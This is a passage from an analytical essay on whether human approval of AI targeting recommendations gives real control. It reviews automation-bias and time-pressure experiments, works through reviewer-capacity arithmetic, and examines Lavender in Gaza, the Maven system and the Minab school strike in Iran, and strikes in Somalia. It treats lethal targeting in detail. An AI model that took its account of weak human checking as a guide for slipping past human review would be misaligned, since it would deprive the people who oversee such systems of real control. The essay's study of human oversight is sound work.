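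*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the most direct challenge to step 1. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's output reduced the aversion. A co-author, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), says participants approved strikes more readily on a human intelligence officer's recommendation than on the system's. The co-author also complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence, and that the assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom.

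The complaint is fair. Much of the case for step 1 rests on general psychology or on civilians, and this study has a far larger military sample than the cadet studies and uses a realistic interface. But soldiers can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they approve 90% of the strikes an intelligence officer recommends and 75% of those the software recommends. They could still be approving most of the software's mistakes. Lower trust also counts as aversion only if the software deserved as much trust as the officers did. The direct test of step 1 is how often soldiers approve wrong recommendations, which a comparison between two sources of information does not measure.

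Other experiments found less difference between human and machine advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then chose, on a five-point scale, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war. When the assistant recommended the fewest total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person changed their answers. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

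The dilemma had no correct answer, so Tossell and colleagues measured the advisers' influence rather than the cadets' errors. Several cadets with the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but as a group they changed their decisions about as often as the cadets with a human adviser. People's stated trust in machines may therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow a machine's advice. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a fully trained human analyst, but if the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to change them for an algorithm than for a human.

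If people yield to human and machine advice about equally, "automation bias" may partly be the ordinary habit of taking advice. That would weaken the idea, which Cummings and Schwarz both emphasise, that computers have a special influence over people. The threat to human control would remain, because step 1 requires only that officers accept the machine's recommendations too readily, whether or not they would do the same for a colleague.

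Working with a machine may still change how people feel about the decision. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The AI's behaviour influenced their choices, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with it. This is consistent with Cummings's idea of a moral buffer, although reported responsibility does not measure how carefully someone checked.

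None of these participants risked a court martial or their career. Real stakes might make officers more cautious about software, as the Israeli results on collateral damage hint, but they could also encourage deference. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander who trusts personal judgement and is wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the best tool available.

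## What do high volume and time pressure do to checking?

Step 3 of the argument for de facto autonomy is that time pressure makes people defer more and check less. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that speed and scale can reduce the human's role to pressing a button. She offers no measurements, but researchers in luggage screening, medicine and vehicle control have tested parts of the claim. Their experiments show fairly consistently that hurried people check less. The results conflict on whether they also defer more, and deferring more does not always lead to more mistakes.

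### Hurried people look at less

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to search X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. A grey mask covered each image except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag a participant had looked at. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other five.

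The group given ten seconds was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the group given five. Missed weapons made up most of the difference. The five-second group's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower on bags with a weapon and 4.0 points lower on bags without one. It also declared bags safe after looking at less of the image.

Time pressure reduced accuracy most where participants didn't expect a weapon. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants found weapons equally well everywhere, but with five they were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was outside the usual quarter. A targeting officer short of time may likewise look for familiar kinds of mistake and miss an unfamiliar one.

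For half of the rounds, participants had an automated aid that announced "threat" or "no threat" before they began to search. They stopped searching harmless bags sooner when they had the aid. The aid was right only 85% of the time, less often than participants working alone (88.3%), and their accuracy fell to 86.3% when they used it.

A highly reliable aid gave a better result in a simulated medical task, in which participants searched an image for target letters. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey found that time pressure impaired detection only when people worked without the aid. People searched less when hurried and also when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed it without checking thoroughly. People with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone. In a luggage study by the same researchers, with 4.5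 or 9 seconds per image, participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, according to Salatino et al.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a task closer to military work. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Showing them more about how the automation produced its advice improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of time pressure.

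All these tasks took seconds, whereas an officer reviewing a parked vehicle as a possible target may have minutes. Whether that is enough depends on how much there is to check. Twelve minutes is plenty of time to compare a photograph with a map, but not enough to watch an hour of drone video.

### Long runs and rare errors

High volume also means repetition. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) note that people, unlike computers, get worse at matching faces the longer they do it. Their own experiment took participants about 22 minutes on average, and the luggage experiment took about an hour. Vigilance could plausibly fall over a ten-hour targeting shift, but experiments this short cannot show by how much.

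The evidence on rare errors is better. If most recommendations are right, a reviewer is looking for something uncommon. People tend to report something less readily as it becomes rarer, so they miss a larger share of real cases and raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students practised first, and the researchers told them what proportion of the images showed cancerous cells. When that proportion was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Miss rates were lower when cancerous cells were more common.

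The students had no machine advice and were not experts, so the 51.1% figure cannot be used as an estimate for targeting staff. But the same mechanism plausibly applies to officers. For them, the rare event is a wrong recommendation, and an officer who expects the software to be right will need stronger evidence to conclude that it is wrong. Rest would not prevent this, because the cause is a bias in how people respond rather than tiredness.

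A reviewer may also reasonably decide that rare errors are not worth the time it takes to find them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the calculation for financial briefs drafted by AI. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4.5%. The researchers then gave the reviewer's job to an AI model and told it the true error rate. It checked more as the rate rose, though not in the pattern their theory predicted.

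The calculation applies to anyone with limited time, though an AI reviewer's behaviour is not evidence about people. When a missed error can kill a family, full checks are worth making even if errors are much rarer. However, missed errors harm the people under the strike, not the officer and unit who spend time checking. If superiors count delays and seldom learn of mistaken strikes, an officer may check much less than the stakes justify.

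### The machine as a shortcut

People who lack time to reach their own judgement can adopt the machine's instead. Hua and colleagues tested this with 129 members of the public, who saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

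Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of rounds after seeing the faces for two seconds, and in 14.8% after seeing them for ten. Some of that increase is expected, because hurried first answers were worse and so the system contradicted them more often. The pairs that the system got wrong are a better test of deference. On those pairs, accuracy fell between the first and final answers by 44.4% in the two-second rounds, 45.3% in the five-second rounds and 31.1% in the ten-second rounds. This roughly matches step 3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two such pairs at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces also produced no significant results.

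Even under time pressure, participants rejected a good deal of the system's correct advice, while also accepting some of its mistakes. They would have scored 92.3% by accepting every answer, but they averaged 77.6% in the two-second rounds and 79.8% in the ten-second rounds.

Professionals were more resistant to wrong advice, but time pressure still affected them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one.

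The time limit did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting mistakes larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's number. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which examines confirmation bias in the same kind of task, measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). Average reliance rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. The experts may not have noticed the shift, since their confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5. Although approving a strike is a yes-or-no decision, the software's estimate of civilian harm is a number, and a hurried officer could drift towards it in the same way.

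In an older experiment by Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, participants acted as planners matching missiles to missions. When the researchers tightened the schedule towards the end, participants called on the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. The increase does not by itself show that they accepted the automation's help unchecked.

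Not all studies find that time pressure increases reliance on automation. In the luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the hurried group depended more on the aid, perhaps because the aid was mediocre and the task fairly easy. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

Deferring more to an aid can even improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 finding by Rice and Keller that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. The benefit depends on the advice being right. In an air traffic control task, Loft (2023) found in *Automated decision aids* that people were more accurate than they were without help when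 the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

### A day of 1,000 recommendations

A simple calculation shows how volume, error rates and checking combine. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real force.

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and that 20 reviewers work ten hours each. Together they have 12,000 minutes, or 12 minutes per target. If every target must pass two successive reviewers, each of them has six minutes. The number of wrong recommendations that get through is:

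errors passed = number of recommendations × error rate × share of errors missed

With an error rate of 5%, 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the reviewers catch 60% of these errors, they miss 20. If they catch only 20%, they miss 40.

Both catch rates are plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At those rates, 33 to 38 of the 50 errors would pass. Targeting is a very different job from reviewing messages, though, so targeting staff might do better or worse.

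Review time is not in the formula, but it affects the result through the share of errors missed. The laboratory results are not enough to determine how that share changes with review time. In the face-matching experiment, average accuracy across first and final answers was 70.2% with two seconds of viewing, 72.4% with five and 73.7% with ten, so viewing for five times as long raised accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points. Cutting review time from 12 minutes to six might therefore lead a reviewer to miss only slightly more errors, or many more if six minutes is too short to open the video at all.

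The example also leaves out any checking by analysts before the recommendations reach the approver. If analysts removed four errors in five, only ten would reach the approver, and eight would pass even at the 20% catch rate. The analysts would probably have removed the easiest ones, so even a careful approver might catch few of the rest. A low catch rate at the last stage would therefore not show that the machine's recommendations had determined the strikes.

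Some errors are also harder to spot than others. Suppose that 25 of the 50 are obvious and reviewers catch them all, but catch only five of the other 25. The catch rate is still 60% and 20 errors still pass, but all 20 are hard to spot. Review time can also vary around the average of 12 minutes per target, since a sensible reviewer might spend two minutes on a launcher in an empty field and half an hour on a house.

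The effect of a second reviewer depends on whether both miss the same errors. Suppose that each catches 40% of errors in a six-minute review and that either can stop a strike. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 40% of what the first missed, and 18 of 50 errors pass. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 30 pass. A single reviewer who caught 60% in a 12-minute review would let 20 pass.

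Several reviewers could realistically miss the same errors. Epping and colleagues warn that people who see similar proportions of rare cases in a similar task can make correlated errors. When they combined seven judgements by majority vote in the group that saw 10% cancerous cells, the vote missed more of those cells than the average student did. Majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If three people each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only about 35% of the time. A chain in which any reviewer can stop the strike avoids that problem, but two officers who see the same misleading image with the same label and confidence score may well both be fooled.

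### Can speed free time for judgement?

Faster analysis gives people more time to think only if the force does not use the saved time to process more targets. Supporters of these systems argue that software can do in seconds what used to take staff most of an hour, leaving staff more time for the legal and moral questions that software cannot settle. The experiments on time pressure support part of this argument, because people who have longer to look generally make fewer mistakes.

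Extending the capacity example, again with invented figures, shows the difference. Suppose reviewers spend eight of their 12 minutes gathering information, and new software cuts those eight minutes to two.

| | Before the new software | Same number of targets | Twice as many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Minutes available per target | 12 | 12 | 6 |
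| Minutes spent gathering information | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes left for judgement | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations at a 5% error rate | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the number of targets stays the same, each reviewer has two and a half times as long for judgement. If the commander doubles the number of targets, reviewers have no more time per target than before, and if they catch the same share of errors, twice as many get through. The software is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the operational tempo the commander chooses.

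The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials compare people working alone with people using AI tools on simulated battle problems. In the second trial, in 2025, human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, and a hurried reviewer could easily overlook them.

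The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account of the same trial, putting the software's accuracy on a par with human performance. Both accounts can be true, because human plans also fail. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, that people in the third trial took around 19 minutes to produce options, and only 48% were viable. The best AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of their options were viable. The comparison favours the machines somewhat, since it sets the best software against human performance in general, but the gap is large.

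These results make it plausible that software could relieve staff of planning work without lowering its quality. An American lieutenant who took part described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. A tool that supports judgement ought to work this way. A Canadian captain predicted that AI would free time for the human aspects of warfare. Elizabeth Frost, the research lead for a later trial, concluded from it that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Henley reports her conclusion in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* but gives no figures.

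The more concrete reports suggest that teams used the saved time to handle more taskings. In a May 2026 trial that combined several of the tools, a captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes him as evidence of the tool's success. His team could instead have completed one tasking in about ten minutes and spent the rest of the hour examining it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data was still being analysed. He too stressed faster decisions and more viable options for commanders.

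Generating more options does not necessarily lead to more strikes, because a commander needs only one good solution per problem. But a person or a machine must still narrow the list. In the second DASH trial, two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person would need nearly 17 hours to look at 6,000 solutions for ten seconds each. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes an arrangement in which the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts and ranks them for a person "who will then just make some final decisions". He calls this person "on the loop", although under Bode's definitions someone who must still authorise each strike would be in the loop.

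The trials also tested a different judgement from the one needed in target recommendation. The tools in the second trial chose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified, so a plan could be viable even if the target was an ambulance. The published results cover speed, the number of options and their viability. They do not include how many flawed options the operators caught, or whether anyone used the time saved to check who was at the target.

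## What is known about how strikes were approved in recent wars?

Step 4 is the claim that approval no longer affects which targets a force strikes. To test it, outsiders would need to know how often officers rejected recommendations and whether the rejected ones were wrong. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published such figures for Gaza, Iran or Somalia. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officers and officials, and from groups that count civilian deaths.

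| | Gaza, 2023–24 | Iran, 2026 | Somalia, 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Lavender | Maven Smart System | early Project Maven image recognition |
| Volume | up to 37,000 people marked | over 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours, 13,000 in a month | 153 alleged strikes in two years; number using Maven unknown |
| Review time | about 20 seconds, by one officer's account; disputed | unknown | unknown |
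| Who approved | intelligence officers | senior commanders, not named | commanders lower in the chain than before |
| Rejection rate | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Known errors | about 10% of a sample, by officers' accounts | the strike on a school in Minab | at least 79 civilian deaths; Maven's part unknown |
| Sources' access | six unnamed officers who took part | unnamed officials; the official inquiry is unpublished | outside monitors without military records |

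### Gaza and the 20-second review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, a system that rates how likely a person is to be a militant. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and having "zero added-value as a human".

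Much of this account describes an instruction, although critics often cite it as an example of automation bias. According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave sweeping permission to use Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name, so an officer could follow the instruction without trusting the software.

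The number of names to review does not fully explain the short reviews either. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name reported handling dozens a day. Sixty 20-second reviews take 20 minutes, so unless other duties filled the shift, the officer could have spent much longer on each name.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules. Both this statement and the officers' accounts could be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did in one period of the war. A log of how long each review took would help to show whether analysts followed the rules.

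Kahn and colleagues, whose West Point experiment found little automation bias among cadets, dispute the claim that strikes were approved in seconds. In a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they call the initial reporting "likely incorrect" and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted as part of the rules of engagement.

The confidence score required to put someone on a target list can greatly affect the number of people listed by mistake. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a commander accepts only very high scores from the software, and the list has 10,000 names, of which 5%, or 500, are wrong. If the commander accepts lower scores, the list grows to 30,000 names, of which 15%, or 4,500, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in both cases, 200 get through under the strict setting and 1,800 under the loose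 one. One of the officers who spoke to +972 likewise said that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar.

The footnote doesn't establish how carefully officers reviewed the names. Reviewers can remove names that the confidence threshold put on the list, so a low threshold makes careful review more important. Even if the reviews took minutes, nobody outside the military knows how many names the reviewers removed.

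The officers also said commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, a rule unrelated to trust in the software. The military says its procedures require reviewers to assess expected civilian harm for each target individually. If the officers are right, a reviewer could have checked every name correctly and still approved strikes that killed many civilians.

### Maven with 20 people

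The best publicly documented American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. According to the New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

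Maven's supporters often cite its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also say the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

These figures suggest that a very small team can now run the process. They give less information about how carefully the team checked targets, because Kahn and colleagues do not report how long it spent on each one, how often it rejected one or how many errors it missed. Much of the reduction in staff may have come from work that software does well, such as moving information between computers. But some of the 2,000 people presumably handled the intelligence themselves and had a chance to notice problems that a team of 20 has to look for deliberately.

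### Iran: a list older than the war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

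A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can review targets in parallel and much of the checking could have taken place before the war. Albergotti's sources said that fixed sites normally come from a list built up over decades by US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, and examined by military lawyers. They said staff would then look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But they were describing usual practice and could not say how thoroughly anyone followed it in February.

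Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available to review targets is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. It is also unclear how many of the first 1,000 targets the software had found. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The software may have discovered new targets, or it may have pulled old ones from the list and ranked them. In the second case, people had chosen the targets long before, and Maven mainly affected which ones the force struck first.

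### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The intended target was a Revolutionary Guards naval base next to the school.

The school had once been part of the base's compound. The Washington Post (2026) examined satellite images and found that separate entrances had appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected.

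In July 2026 Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on many Iranian targets was badly out of date, citing three unnamed sources. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

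According to Xinhua's account of the CNN report, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), both of the military's target databases indicated that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing officers to supply targets quickly, so analysts first updated the ones that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, the information on many lower-priority targets was still old, and the entry for the school was about ten years out of date.

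If this account is right, Minab is an awkward example of automation bias, because the commanders disregarded warnings that were themselves computer output. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes the warnings as alerts within the software that staff used to develop targets. Greater deference to these alerts might have saved the school. The case fits steps 2 and 3 of the argument better, since staff had too many targets to check and too little time, although the pressure came from their own leaders.

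An officer could still have deferred to the system at another point, by accepting a high-priority recommendation without asking how old the underlying entry was. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target.

Albergotti's sources, by contrast, blamed human analysts for the error and thought AI probably would not have made it. They pointed out that image-comparison software can detect changes such as a new wall and that even an internet search could have revealed the school. It is not known whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

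Much of this disagreement may be about different stages of the same mistake. People failed to update an entry, software may have moved it up a list, and a person then approved the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that shows only that someone formally approved the strike, which few people doubted. De facto autonomy depends on whether the approver saw the warning and whether an objection would have stopped the strike.

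In Minab the force knew that a building was there but was wrong about who used it, so Maven's record at recognising objects has little bearing on this case. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that the system correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or other poor conditions, the system identified fewer than 30%. Those figures are a good reason to check a label such as "rocket launcher" in the earlier invented example.

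### What the inquiries have and have not settled

American investigators concluded early on that the United States had carried out the strike and that outdated data were at least part of the cause. They also examined whether AI models or other data software had caused the mistake, according to The New York Times. Their answer has not been published. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and that Central Command kept them. An official said the failures went back years and needed more examination. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

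After a notable strike, analysts usually review all the relevant intelligence in the third stage of a damage assessment, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. The sources also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from those interviews.

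That restriction could affect later approvals, because reviewers who never hear of mistakes have less reason to look for them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

One known disaster among 13,000 targets does not show that errors were extremely rare. The Minab strike drew attention because so many children died. Other mistaken strikes may have killed fewer people, or destroyed empty buildings, without prompting any inquiry.

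Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The Minab strike supports part of their warning, because people approved it despite alerts that the information was old, and so their approval did not work as a safeguard. But a careless approval based on a paper list could have failed in the same way, and the public evidence does not show that AI made the failure more likely.

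### Somalia: more strikes and looser rules

The record from Somalia is longer but less detailed. In December 2017 Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, brought its image-recognition software to an American base there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars co-published by the Intercept, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

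| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to the higher average toll per strike.

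The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, because the counts are small. The fractions in the table imply roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and a little over 30 out of 153 afterwards.

Even a clear difference would not show what caused it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement that American forces have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the deaths per strike or both.

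Shabibi acknowledges the problem. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the analysis compares two periods rather than strikes with and without Maven. Separating the effects would require records of which strikes under the same rules used Maven, or a similar campaign in which the rules loosened but Maven was not introduced. The analysis found no sign that civilian harm fell in Somalia, which undercuts the claim that AI visibly reduced it, but Maven may still have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more.

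Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The change of organisation falls halfway through the "after" period, so some of the increase in the counts might reflect more thorough recording. The official figures are far lower. As of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed in a strike near El Buur in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020).

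That strike led to one of the few publicly available inquiries. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation, which accepted that the woman and child had died but found that the force had followed standard procedures. An approval can therefore follow standard procedures and still result in civilian deaths. Whether Maven contributed to this strike is unknown.

Human rights groups blamed the rules well before Maven's role became public. In 2019 Amnesty International investigated five strikes that had killed 14 people and argued that the broader mandate had created the conditions for such deaths. According to The Intercept (2019), Africa Command disputed a retired general's description of its targeting standards but declined, for security reasons, to say what they were.

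Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria where Maven's role is better documented. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

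In this case, the software's output led to an attack that might not otherwise have happened. But on this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody then had to decide that the people in it were a threat, and no public source explains how the commander reached that conclusion or how long it took. If the survivor's account is true, the fatal mistake may have been this human decision.

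### Deference or permissive orders?

High approval rates can result from deference to the software or from permissive orders. An officer who defers approves a target that they would have rejected after examining the intelligence more carefully. Under permissive orders, an officer may check carefully and still approve, because the rules allow a weak identification or many civilian deaths. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether officers approved recommendations that broke the rules then in force, or whether tightening the rules reduced strikes while the software stayed the same.

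The wartime record has no such test, but it contains more direct evidence of permissive orders and pressure from above than of misplaced trust in the machine. In Gaza, the same officers who described 20-second reviews also said they had permission to skip the deeper check. In the Minab case, senior commanders reportedly knew that target data needed updating and went ahead. The rules in Somalia loosened just before Maven arrived. None of the accounts describes an officer who had the time, information and freedom to reject a recommendation but approved it out of trust in the machine.

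Officers may have trusted the software too much even where there is no evidence that they did. A permissive order leaves a document or a memory of the instruction, but an officer who defers too readily may have nothing to report. Laboratory experiments can detect such deference because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In war, investigators may not learn which were wrong until months later, if at all.

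The two explanations can both apply, because commanders may loosen the rules when they trust the software. For example, if commanders in Gaza stopped checking individual names because the reported sample check found Lavender right about 90% of the time, the army as a whole was relying on the machine, even if the officers at the screens were not. Whether that was automation bias depends on whether the commanders overestimated the system or understood that about one name in ten was wrong and accepted those errors.

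In the second case the commanders knowingly accepted the errors, so better-calibrated trust would not have changed their decision. The result would still resemble the earlier hypothetical order requiring staff to accept every recommendation above a certain score. An officer who only confirms that the target is a man has little influence over which men the force attacks, while the commander who sets the threshold has a great deal. If the officers' account is accurate, step 4 was nearly true of those reviews even if step 1 was not.

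The evidence from Iran supports a weaker conclusion. No source describes an order to accept Maven's recommendations automatically, and the force reportedly updated its intelligence on the targets it considered most dangerous. The same headquarters may therefore have done real checks on a missile launcher and almost none on a fixed site that nobody had looked at in years, even though it approved both on the same day.

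## Can training, interface design or slower approval restore real checking?

The evidence so far suggests that changing how forces use the software can partly restore real checking. People tend to catch more errors when they have separate evidence and enough time to examine it, so the most promising remedies also slow approval. Explanations from the software often just make people more trusting. If no remedy reliably led officers to catch wrong recommendations, de facto autonomy would be a fault in the whole arrangement of having a person approve a machine's proposals, rather than a repairable fault in how forces use the software.

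### Training people on how the software fails

A reviewer who knows that a model confuses ambulances with rocket launchers in poor light knows when to check its output more carefully. Even a general warning can help. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one study, 93 people used an AI tool to choose job candidates. Those who had learned that the tool could make mistakes checked its output more thoroughly, which led to better decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility had no significant effect on checking. This seems to conflict with the flight-simulation study Cummings reported, in which having to justify one's performance reduced automation bias. However, expecting to explain a decision may affect people differently from hearing that they are responsible for it.

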